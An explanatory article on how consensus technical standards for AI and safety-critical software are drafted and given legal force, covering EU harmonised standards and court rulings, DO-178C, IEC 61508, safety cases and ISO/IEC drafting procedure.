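# How consensus technical standards for AI safety get written, who shapes them, and whether following them makes systems safer

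## What is a consensus standard, and how does it gain legal force?

A technical standard is a document that sets out common rules, guidelines or characteristics for a product or activity. Standards cover screw threads, paper sizes and electrical plugs, as well as much of the safety engineering in aircraft, factories and hospitals. Committees now write them for artificial intelligence too, and lawmakers have come to rely on them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires in general terms that a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but it leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Following these standards is formally voluntary. Volunteers write them, and most are employed by a company or other organisation with an interest in the result.

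In ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, the two main international bodies, ISO and IEC, define a standard as a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. ISO/IEC Guide 2, their shared vocabulary, defines consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus "need not imply unanimity", according to a note to the definition reproduced in the IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia (*consensus*, 2013).

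Every qualifier in that definition allows a text to go forward over somebody's objection. Suppose twenty delegates are settling a standard on AI risk management, and a consumer group wants compulsory outside testing. If the group objects once and then gives way, its opposition was not sustained. If it holds out, the chair may still decide that the point is not substantial, or that the group is not an important part of the interests concerned. A majority is not enough for consensus, though. Three large manufacturers that refuse to move on a central clause can hold up a text that the other seventeen delegates want. And because the test is the absence of opposition, an organisation that could not afford to send anyone does not prevent consensus, although the committee is supposed to seek its views.

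### Who writes standards, and who pays

| Body | Who belongs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| ISO (most subjects) and IEC (electrical technology) | One national body per country | Members' dues, sales of standards |
| CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts | National bodies of the EU states and some neighbours | Members' dues, EU grants, sales of standards |
| ETSI (European telecommunications) | Companies, public authorities and universities, which join directly | Mainly members' fees |
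| IEEE (a professional society of engineers) | Individuals and companies | Dues, sales, other income of the society |
| RTCA (a US non-profit for aviation) | Manufacturers, airlines, government agencies | Dues and sales |
| NIST (an agency of the US Department of Commerce) | No members; its own staff write, with public comment | US taxpayers |

NIST is a government agency and, unlike the other bodies, can publish a document without consensus. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that companies often use alongside the committee standards.

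The last column leaves out the experts' time because employers mostly pay for it and the standards bodies seldom do. The bodies sell the finished text. The full set of standards behind a single EU law can cost hundreds of euros, according to Fortuna, in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc’s standards bodies' funding*, and the income from these sales later became the subject of a lawsuit.

### What a standard can ask for, and who checks

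A performance standard sets a measurable result that a product must reach and leaves the maker free to choose the material and method. For example, a standard for household stepladders might require the top step to carry 150 kilograms without bending by more than a centimetre, which anyone with weights and a ruler can check.

A process standard governs how the maker works and what it records. The maker must list the ways the ladder could fail, have a second engineer review the design, and record every change and test. The standard need not specify a load. A management system standard is a process standard for the whole organisation. The directors adopt a safety policy, put someone in charge of it, review risks at intervals, commission audits and correct what the auditors find. The best-known example is ISO 9001, on quality, which firms in any industry can follow. ISO/IEC 42001, published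 in 2023, is the equivalent for organisations that build or use AI.

A firm can fully meet a process standard and a management system standard and still sell a ladder that buckles at 90 kilograms. The firm's own reviews should catch the fault, but whether they usually do is an empirical question. This is the key question for AI, because most AI standards so far concern process or management.

Conformity assessment means checking that a product or an organisation meets a standard. The maker can do this itself and sign a declaration, or an outside body can do it and issue a certificate, which is called certification. Accreditation means that a national accreditation body examines the certifier and confirms that it is competent. ISO itself does not certify anyone. These checks add nothing to what the standard requires, so a buyer who sees the ladder firm's ISO 9001 certificate learns that an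 auditor found its management system in order, but not how much load its ladders can bear.

### How a voluntary text comes to bind

A standard gains legal force most directly when a law names it and requires its use. According to highlights of a March 2026 hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, normally voluntary standards can become mandatory in this way (EESC, 2026). EU chemicals law does this for nickel. It caps the amount that a necklace or watch strap may release at 0.5 micrograms per square centimetre per week and requires makers to use CEN's test methods to show that they comply. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, therefore regarded the testing standard as "manifestly mandatory".

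Regulators can also take a softer approach and recognize a standard as an "acceptable means of compliance". The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts RTCA's DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, as one way to satisfy its airworthiness rules. A manufacturer may propose another method but must persuade the regulator that it is as good. Much of the standard's force comes from the expense of doing so. The CJEU likewise observed that a firm that doesn't follow a European standard may find it difficult or even impossible to prove compliance another way, such as through an individual expert report, because of the paperwork and expense.

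Buyers can also impose a standard without legislation. A ministry or hospital, for example, can make ISO 9001 certification a condition of sale by writing it into a tender.

Finally, judges in common-law countries often admit a published standard in negligence cases as evidence of due care, meaning what a reasonably careful firm would have done, but they do not treat it as conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios, although few owners at the time supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole trade may lag behind what prudence requires. A firm that follows a weak standard to the letter could likewise be found negligent.

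### The European route

The EU has turned the voluntary standard into a regular part of its lawmaking. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, opened in September 2025, the European Commission described the route, which runs as follows:

1. The legislature writes only "essential requirements" into the law. This has been the practice since a 1985 reform known as the New Approach.
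2. The Commission sends a request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, with the content the standard must cover and a deadline. For the AI Act it did so in 2023 and issued an amended request in 2025.
3. The standards body drafts the text, opens it to public comment and puts it to a vote of its members. For AI, the work falls to JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Commission officials attend as observers, without a vote.
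4. The Commission reviews the finished standard against the law and its own request.
5. If satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Lawyers call this citation.
6. Whoever then follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity: the authorities must take it that the product meets the legal requirements which the standard covers.

A standard that a European body writes at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. Its value comes from the presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on AI standards that this presumption moves the burden of proof onto public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. A company may show compliance by other means, but then it bears the burden of proof.

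The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 the first citation of a standard for high-risk AI. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. A developer that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, but not its separate requirement for model accuracy.

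Step 4 is the public authorities' main control over the content, but it is limited. The European Commission checks whether a text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, whether others could reproduce its tests, and whether it offers the level of protection that the law demands. If the text meets those conditions, the Commission has no power to interfere with its technical substance. The Commission also checks that requirements concern the product's design and properties rather than the maker's competence or resources. A quality management standard is hard to reconcile with that rule, although the AI Act itself obliges developers to run a quality management system. The review can still affect which standard is used, as when the Commission judged the existing ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for that part of the Act because its concept of risk and its overall aim were different.

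After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If a standard is missing or inadequate, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications". It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so for AI.

These rules may change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2012 regulation that governs the system (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The Commission aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The proposal would set firmer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute.

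### What the Court of Justice decided

In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the CJEU considered whether texts with this much legal effect are law even though private committees write them. The case began after the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre cracked so badly that nobody could use the building. The builder, James Elliott, spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier of the crushed stone under the floors. An Irish court traced the damage to pyrite, a mineral that contains sulphur. Tests showed that the stone did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised European standard, particularly on sulphur, and the court concluded that the supplier had breached its contract to deliver goods of merchantable quality. The Irish Supreme Court then asked the CJEU about the legal status of harmonised standards.

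The CJEU held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference, because the standard determines whether a product enjoys the presumption of conformity. Private drafting did not change this, since the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work. The Court could therefore interpret the standard as it interprets other EU law. It also reaffirmed that member states may not impose extra requirements on products that comply. The committee's choices therefore carry more weight than "voluntary" implies, because a national authority that finds a harmonised standard too weak cannot simply add a rule of its own.

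The second half of the ruling limits the legal effect of compliance. The Court held that the presumption exists so that goods can circulate freely in the EU, and that an Irish judge in a contract dispute need not presume that complying stone is fit for its purpose. The standard also did not dictate how or when the buyer had to test the stone. Compliance allowed the product to be sold but gave the seller no automatic defence against a customer. It is less certain that the same holds for AI, because the Court relied on the fact that the construction law aimed only to remove barriers to trade, whereas the AI Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

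If harmonised standards are part of the law, citizens should arguably not have to buy them. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission in 2018 for free copies of four standards, three on the safety of toys and the one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect CEN's commercial interests. A lower EU court sided with the Commission in 2021, noting that sales are a vital part of standards bodies' funding. In March 2024 the CJEU overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the rule of law requires free access to the law, partly so that the people a rule protects can check whether companies obey it.

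The Court did not rule on copyright. CEN and CENELEC maintained that their copyright was intact, while the applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of the European system, as Fortuna reported. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024), a legal commentary, argued that the Commission must now publish harmonised standards without waiting for a request, but conceded that the ruling's reach was somewhat ambiguous.

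The European Commission argues that until it publishes the reference to a standard, the standard gives nobody a presumption of conformity, has no legal effect and is not part of EU law. The right of access from 2024 therefore does not extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and the Commission says it must refuse to release them where this would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This position follows from the Court's reasoning, which rested on legal effects, but it means the public gains a right to read the rules only after the committee has made every choice in them. The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint about this from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness while AI standards are still in development, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission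 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

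## Why do safety standards for software prescribe a process instead of a result?

A standard for stepladders can set a load the ladder must hold, because anyone can test it by putting weights on the top step. For the software that flies an airliner, the equivalent would be a maximum rate of dangerous failures, and aviation regulators do use such a rate. A failure that would bring down the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which US and European guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Rushby (2011) reconstructs this figure in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failures, there are a hundred ways to lose an aircraft. For the whole fleet to retire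 without a crash, each of these failures can occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

The main software standards nevertheless don't require a manufacturer to show by measurement that its software meets such a number, largely for arithmetic reasons.

### How long a test would take

Assume that dangerous failures arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that the software runs for T hours without one is then e^(−λT). A program that really does fail at the rate λ may survive the test by luck, so the tester chooses T long enough to push the probability of such luck down to some small value α. Setting e^(−λT) equal to α and solving for T gives:

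T = −ln(α) / λ

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and −ln(α) is about 4.6. With λ at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the software must run for 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, without a dangerous failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 525 years. If one failed, the engineers would have to repair the program and start again.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that a single copy of a program meeting this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and that testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also considered whether engineers could shorten the test by extrapolating from how much a program improves as they remove bugs. In an earlier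 experiment, one program's probability of failing on a given input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the target and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees software run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To give even odds for a billion hours, the observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing, unless they already had strong grounds for confidence.

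Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development method gives only weak grounds for confidence in the software it produces. If a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in ten uses, the eleventh product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no agreed measure of resemblance. The argument therefore counts against both certifying software by its process and certifying it by testing.

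*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) explains that any such test is also informative only if the inputs follow the same distribution as in later use and the testers notice every failure. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

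For modest targets, though, the number of tests is manageable. Showing with 99% confidence that a shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Because they can't do so in every case, he expects standards to leave it out, and a company that merely follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers can be trusted.

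So the testing problem explains why a standard for flight controls prescribes a process, but not why a standard for a less critical product does. Many uses of AI are less critical than flight controls. A few thousand trials could show whether a system that screens job applicants makes a certain kind of error more than once in a thousand cases, if the trials resembled real applications and someone could tell which answers were wrong.

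### What DO-178C requires

The aviation committees explained in the standard itself that they set no numerical limits on software errors because no existing way of estimating them was trustworthy enough for certification. The rest of the standard describes good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini, who quoted the committees' explanation in 1993, said bluntly that a very low failure probability is required but that, since nobody can prove it has been achieved, an insufficient method of certification will be used instead.

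Under DO-178C, the current version, the aircraft manufacturer's engineers first carry out a hazard analysis, asking what would happen if each aircraft function stopped, went wrong or acted when it shouldn't. The worst consequence determines an assurance level, a grade of rigour from A to E, which determines how many objectives the software developer must meet. The counts in the table are from Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, and the rates are from Rushby. The rates apply to the aircraft function, not to its software alone.

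| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives | What tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: probable loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous: crew may be unable to cope, some people may die | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: significant, but short of hazardous | 10⁻⁵ | 63 | Every statement |
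| D | Minor | No comparable target | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | None | 0 | No requirement |

A typical objective is that the detailed software requirements comply with those of the wider system. Others concern plans, change control and problem reporting. The developer must meet some objectives "with independence", which means that someone other than the person who did the work checks it, and the number of such objectives rises steeply towards Level A. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves much of the oversight to engineers who are approved by the agency but employed by the manufacturers. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a fox guarding a henhouse, but adds that these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would.

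### A decision with three conditions

The coverage rule for Level A is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose a program may raise the spoilers, wing panels that press a landing aircraft onto the runway, if the left wheels bear weight (A) or the right wheels do (B), and the pilot has armed the system (C). The decision is then "(A or B) and C".

Two tests are enough to make each condition, and the decision as a whole, both true and false. One sets all three conditions to true and the other sets them all to false, as in Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)*, a page by a seller of testing tools. But a program would pass both tests even if somebody had typed "and" instead of "or", or if it ignored the right wheels. MC/DC is stricter because the tester must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own while the others stay fixed, which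 takes four tests here.

| Test | A: left wheels | B: right wheels | C: armed | Raise spoilers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left wheels, and the outcome changes. Tests 2 and 3 isolate the right wheels in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate the arming switch. The program with the mistyped "and" now fails test 1. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, while testing every possible combination would take 1,024.

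That is still a lot of work across a whole aircraft. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers called the rule difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant. Rushby defends the rule for reasons besides thorough testing. Testers must derive their tests from the written requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach every branch only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. Any branch they can't reach is code that the requirements don't call for.

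MC/DC testing can't reveal that a requirement was wrong. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw with one side touching down well before the other. Its designers had required reverse thrust to stay off until there was weight on both sides. The software met that requirement, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. According to Rushby, practically all software failures in flight come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors.

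### Why more checking should mean fewer failures

The hazard analysis yields a tolerable failure rate, but the objectives in DO-178C all concern whether the software is correct. Developers do more checking at higher levels. The standard gives little explanation of how more checking lowers the failure rate, so Holloway, a NASA engineer, tried to reconstruct the missing argument. In his preliminary sorting of the 71 objectives for Level A, only 21 bore directly on whether the finished software was correct. Another 36 gave reasons to trust the evidence of correctness, and 14 set the context.

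Rushby offers a way to connect the two, building on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others. Software either contains a dangerous flaw or it doesn't, and flawless software never fails dangerously. In simplified form:

P(failure) ≤ P(flawed) × P(failure, if flawed)

Careful development reduces the first factor, and testing puts a limit on the second. Nuclear regulators set the first factor to 1, which assumes the software is flawed, and require enough random testing to show that the protection system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 demands. If they accepted that good development gives a 90% chance of flawless software, testing to one in 100 would support the same claim. Aviation regulators in effect set the second factor to 1 and rely entirely on the development process to make flaws improbable. The formula shows how a process standard could work, but using it requires an estimate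 of how probable flaws are after Level A development, which the standard does not provide.

### Industry, cars and medical devices

Other industries adopted similar schemes. IEC 61508, which dates from the late 1990s, covers electronic safety systems in most sectors outside aviation and medicine. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4. If a safety function works continuously, its rate of dangerous failures must stay below 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 and below 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. A function that acts only on demand, such as closing an emergency shutdown valve, may fail at most once in ten demands at SIL 1 and once in 10,000 at SIL 4.

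These performance targets apply only to random failures of the whole function, such as a worn-out relay, as Ladkin pointed out in 2015. IEC 61508 classes software faults as "systematic" and sets no rate for them. Its tables instead recommend or highly recommend techniques at each SIL. One entry for the most critical software is "formal methods", the use of mathematical logic to specify and check programs. In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011), Ladkin notes that there are hundreds of such methods and asks whether a company has complied if a summer intern does the proofs for course credit. He finds no reliably demonstrated causal connection between the listed methods and the quality of the product, which also depends on how well people apply them.

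According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about a system.

ISO 26262 (2011, revised in 2018) adapts IEC 61508 to cars. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, the share of driving time in which the hazard could arise, and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent harm. Unintended full braking on a motorway is likely to score highly on all three. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Like IEC 61508, the standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, but for software it requires activities and lists techniques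 in tables. At level D, it highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

IEC 62304 (2006, amended in 2015) governs software in medical devices and sorts it into three classes, according to whether a failure could cause no injury, a minor injury, or serious injury or death. It requires makers to document the detailed design of every unit of software in the most serious class, but not in the mildest. It deals with the measurement problem by requiring makers to assume a 100% probability of failure when they classify their software, and to consider only how bad the consequences would be.

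### How committees wrote and revised DO-178

DO-178 became detailed because companies and regulators kept disagreeing about what was enough to comply. RTCA, the US aviation body, convened the first committee in 1980 and published DO-178 in January 1982 with EUROCAE, its European counterpart. *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011) describes that version as a set of best practices with no specific objectives. Applicants were supposed to "meet the intent". The 1985 revision, DO-178A, required a defined process and documents to prove it. But many companies were new to aviation software and didn't know how to comply, and authorities in different regions interpreted the text differently. Projects failed because of disputes between applicants and regulators. DO-178B, a complete rewrite published in 1992, introduced the five levels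 and tables of objectives that both sides could check.

When RTCA and EUROCAE reopened DO-178B in 2005, companies had been building tools, training and certified products around it for thirteen years. According to Holloway, the new committee was told to stay compatible with DO-178B except where this would leave safety or newer technology inadequately covered. Some members wanted to require an analysis of the product's actual safety, but they didn't prevail. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* reports that the consensus was to change as little as necessary and to make certification neither harder nor easier than before. AdaCore sells software tools to this market, but Holloway also describes DO-178C as an update and not a substantial revision.

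The committee kept the core text and put new techniques into supplements. One supplement covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that code has some property. DO-178B often used the word "test", so a company with such a proof could still find it hard to skip the corresponding test. The supplement now lets a company earn credit for a proof if the method can't miss an error, even if it can raise false alarms. Other supplements were harder to settle. Elliott, a Boeing engineer who took part, recalls that the group on object-oriented programming, a common way of building programs from reusable parts, made little progress for two years and recovered only with new people and a new direction. He remarks that the committees consist of "volunteers" and that the meaning of "consensus" changes as the effort drags on.

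A vote of the full committee could also be overruled. DO-178B had a sister document, DO-278, for software on the ground, such as air traffic control. According to Ferrell (2008), a consultant and committee member writing in *Perspectives*, the committee voted repeatedly to merge the two. RTCA's management committee overruled those votes at the urging of the full committee's own chair. The FAA's representatives on the management committee reasoned that suppliers of ground systems were less mature and couldn't necessarily meet the stricter objectives. Ferrell replied that less mature suppliers call for stricter rules. He thought the decision was political and economic. Under the FAA's argument, the level of rigour depended partly on what suppliers could manage.

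RTCA published DO-178C in December 2011, three years late. The main text and the four supplements approved with it came to 700 pages. Adams (2012), in *Embedded Avionics*, reports complaints that software tool vendors had too much influence, especially over the supplement on model-based development, in which tools generate code from diagrams. The vendors knew the subject better than the aircraft manufacturers or the regulators did, and the wording would help or hurt their products. One participant told Adams that the FAA hadn't exercised much control. Most of her sources are anonymous, and she doesn't identify a clause that the vendors distorted. RTCA's president, Margaret Jenny, praised the process, telling Aviation Today (2012) that it gives all stakeholders a hearing and has served the industry well for over 75 years.

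### The rival approach: safety cases

The DO-178C committee declined to require product-based analysis, but Britain's Ministry of Defence had already made it the centre of Defence Standard 00-56, in the form of a "safety case". The 2007 edition, which Holloway quotes, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The developer states a claim, for example that a fire in the cargo hold won't bring down the aircraft. The developer then breaks this into smaller claims (detectors will notice the fire, extinguishers will suppress it, a false alarm won't cause a new danger) and attaches tests, calculations or operating records to each. A goal-based standard requires such an argument but largely leaves the methods to the developer.

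UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards body UL, applies the idea to self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must address, and calls for an independent assessment. The developer has to propose what counts as safe enough and defend it, because the standard sets no minimum number of test miles or maximum accident rate. A goal-based standard therefore isn't necessarily a performance standard.

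Rushby sees advantages in both safety cases and standards. A safety case fits the particular system, so it can direct effort to the real dangers and leave room for new technology. A generic standard may be burdensome in one area and too lax in another, and nobody may notice the gap, because certification only checks whether the evidence satisfies the standard. But a standard also draws on decades of experience from many companies and sets a minimum. Rushby suggests that the two are more alike than they seem, because a standards committee in effect works out a safety case for a whole class of products but publishes only the list of evidence, not the argument.

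The most notorious safety case was for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. An independent review found the safety case worthless. The people who compiled it had largely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe, and looked for documents to confirm this. The British standard required a compelling argument but could not ensure that anyone tried to refute it. More generally, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong, and not only because of bad faith.

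Regulators may also struggle to judge such arguments. An inspector checking compliance with a prescriptive standard needs to know the methods it prescribes, but critics say that assessing a safety case requires understanding any method a developer might choose, as well as some skill in logic. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, found this claim plausible but untested, and outlined a survey and some small experiments to test it. They expected hardly any regulators to take part. If the critics are right, the problem would be worse for AI, because developers usually know far more about their systems than regulators do.

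### What changes when the software is a trained model

All these standards assume that people decide what a program should do, write it down, and then write code that does it. To build a machine-learning model, such as one that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images, engineers instead choose a general structure and a large set of examples. An automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples.

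DO-178C relies on complete written requirements. According to Holloway, it assumes that if the requirements given to the software team are valid, showing that the code is correct is enough to show that it is safe. Engineers can require a car to detect pedestrians at 50 metres, but they can't describe what a pedestrian looks like in every pose, costume and kind of weather, which is why they use a trained model. Training examples take the place of the detailed requirement, so a reviewer can't spot an omission, such as too few people in wheelchairs, by noticing a missing sentence.

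Developers must also be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. The code that runs a neural network may be short and traceable, but it consists mostly of multiplication and addition and would be much the same for a model that recognises cats. The pedestrian detector differs from that model in its weights, and usually no single weight corresponds to any requirement.

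Test coverage then no longer shows how complete the testing is. In the spoiler program, each of the four tests exercised a different part of the logic. In a typical neural network, processing one photograph can run nearly every line of code, so a tester could report full statement coverage after a single image. Researchers have proposed measuring the share of artificial neurons that the tests activate instead, but a high share doesn't show that the test images include the situations that matter on the road.

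In Rushby's formula, careful development helps by raising the chance that the software has no dangerous flaw at all. If a pedestrian detector misses one person in 500 on its own test images, we already know it is flawed. The formula's first factor, the probability of a flaw, is then 1, and the safety argument depends entirely on how often the model fails in use. Good data and careful training may well reduce that rate, but only measurement can show by how much. Process standards therefore lose their main theoretical support for systems like this, whose failure rates are often high enough to measure.

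### How the standards bodies are adapting

ISO and IEC have so far tried to extend the existing schemes. SC 42, their joint subcommittee on AI, wrote ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) with IEC's specialists in functional safety. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI components by how directly they affect safety, from those that make safety decisions automatically to those that can't influence such decisions. It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I and, with additional methods, for Class II. No known set of methods is enough for Class III.

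Much of the advice for the middle class concerns the design around the model. A learned controller might steer a robot arm while a simple conventional program watches its speed and cuts the power if anyone comes too close. The developer can certify the simple program in the traditional way. Rushby had recommended such monitors for aircraft, since a small program has a realistic chance of being flawless. The approach works only if a simple rule can recognise the danger. A rule can check speed and distance, but it is hard to think of a comparable one for bad medical advice from a chatbot. The successor to TR 5469, a technical specification called ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements, with further guidance and worked examples in separate parts.

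In December 2024, ISO published a document for the car industry, ISO/PAS 8800, as a publicly available specification (PAS), which is provisional and needs less agreement than a full standard. It supplements ISO 26262 and treats training data much as older standards treat code. Developers specify what a dataset must contain, check it for gaps and errors, control changes to it, and monitor the system after the car is on the road. They must also set out an argument that the AI component is safe enough, which brings the safety case into a family of standards that had relied heavily on tables of techniques. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss, so the manufacturer has to derive that figure for its own vehicle and justify it.

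## How does a proposal become an international AI standard?

ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for organisations that build or use AI, went through the full drafting procedure. A provisional document such as ISO/PAS 8800 can skip parts of it. SC 42, part of the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology (JTC 1), assigned the drafting to its Working Group 1. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is dated 22 September 2023. National standards bodies voted on it from 6 October to 1 December, and ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard on 18 December.

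At that time JTC 1 had its own rulebook, ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023). A single edition of the ISO/IEC Directives replaced it on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had announced in May. The table gives the current rules from ISO/IEC (2026). "P-members" are countries that have signed up to work actively in a committee and must vote. Each country has one vote, whatever its size.

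| Document | Who decides | Time | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | P-members | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus enough countries offering experts |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | No ballot | Consensus in the group |
| Committee draft | The committee's chair | 8 to 16 weeks for comments | Consensus of the P-members, as the chair judges it |
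| Enquiry draft | All national bodies | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies | 6 weeks (8 for ISO/IEC 42001) | The same as for the enquiry draft |
| Published standard | ISO and IEC's central offices | 6 weeks | Correction of errors |

### Proposal and working draft

A new standard can be proposed by a country's standards body, the secretariat of the committee responsible, another committee or certain outside organisations. The proposer must justify the work, nominate a project leader and make every effort to attach a first draft. Management system standards need an additional justification. A vote against the proposal counts only if the country gives a reason.

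At least five of the P-members that voted in favour must also name experts to do the work, or four if the committee has 16 P-members or fewer. A widely supported proposal can therefore stall because too few members name experts. The proposer may then ask for another four-week round to find more.

The project then goes to a working group, where a convenor runs the meetings and looks for agreement. The committee appoints the convenor for terms of up to three years, which it can renew without limit. The project leader manages the individual document. The committee may also appoint a project editor, who maintains the text and adds the group's agreed changes. People in these roles must set aside their national positions. Experts nominated by a country also act in a personal capacity, although the ISO/IEC Directives recommend that they stay in close contact with the body that nominated them.

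Nobody votes on a working draft, so disagreement among the experts can delay it for a long time. The main pressure to settle is a deadline. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the enquiry stage within 30 months or the final stage of approval within 36, though they can grant one extension of up to 12 months. The deadline puts the most pressure on participants who want a standard, because those content without one lose little by waiting. If the committee can't resolve every technical issue in time, it can instead publish a technical specification, which needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, with no separate limit on votes against.

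### Comments and consensus

Countries have their main opportunity to change a standard's content at the committee draft stage. Each country's standards body convenes a national mirror committee of experts and interested organisations, which discusses the draft and decides the country's comments. Each comment goes on a standard form with the clause it concerns, its type (general, technical or editorial), the reason for it and proposed new wording.

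The secretariat compiles the comments within four weeks, and the working group then usually goes through them at a meeting. A contested draft can attract hundreds of comments. The group may accept a comment, accept it with changes or reject it, but the committee must respond to every one. If the changes to the draft are large, the committee circulates another draft, and this can happen several times. The chair can skip the committee draft if the working group's experts already agree.

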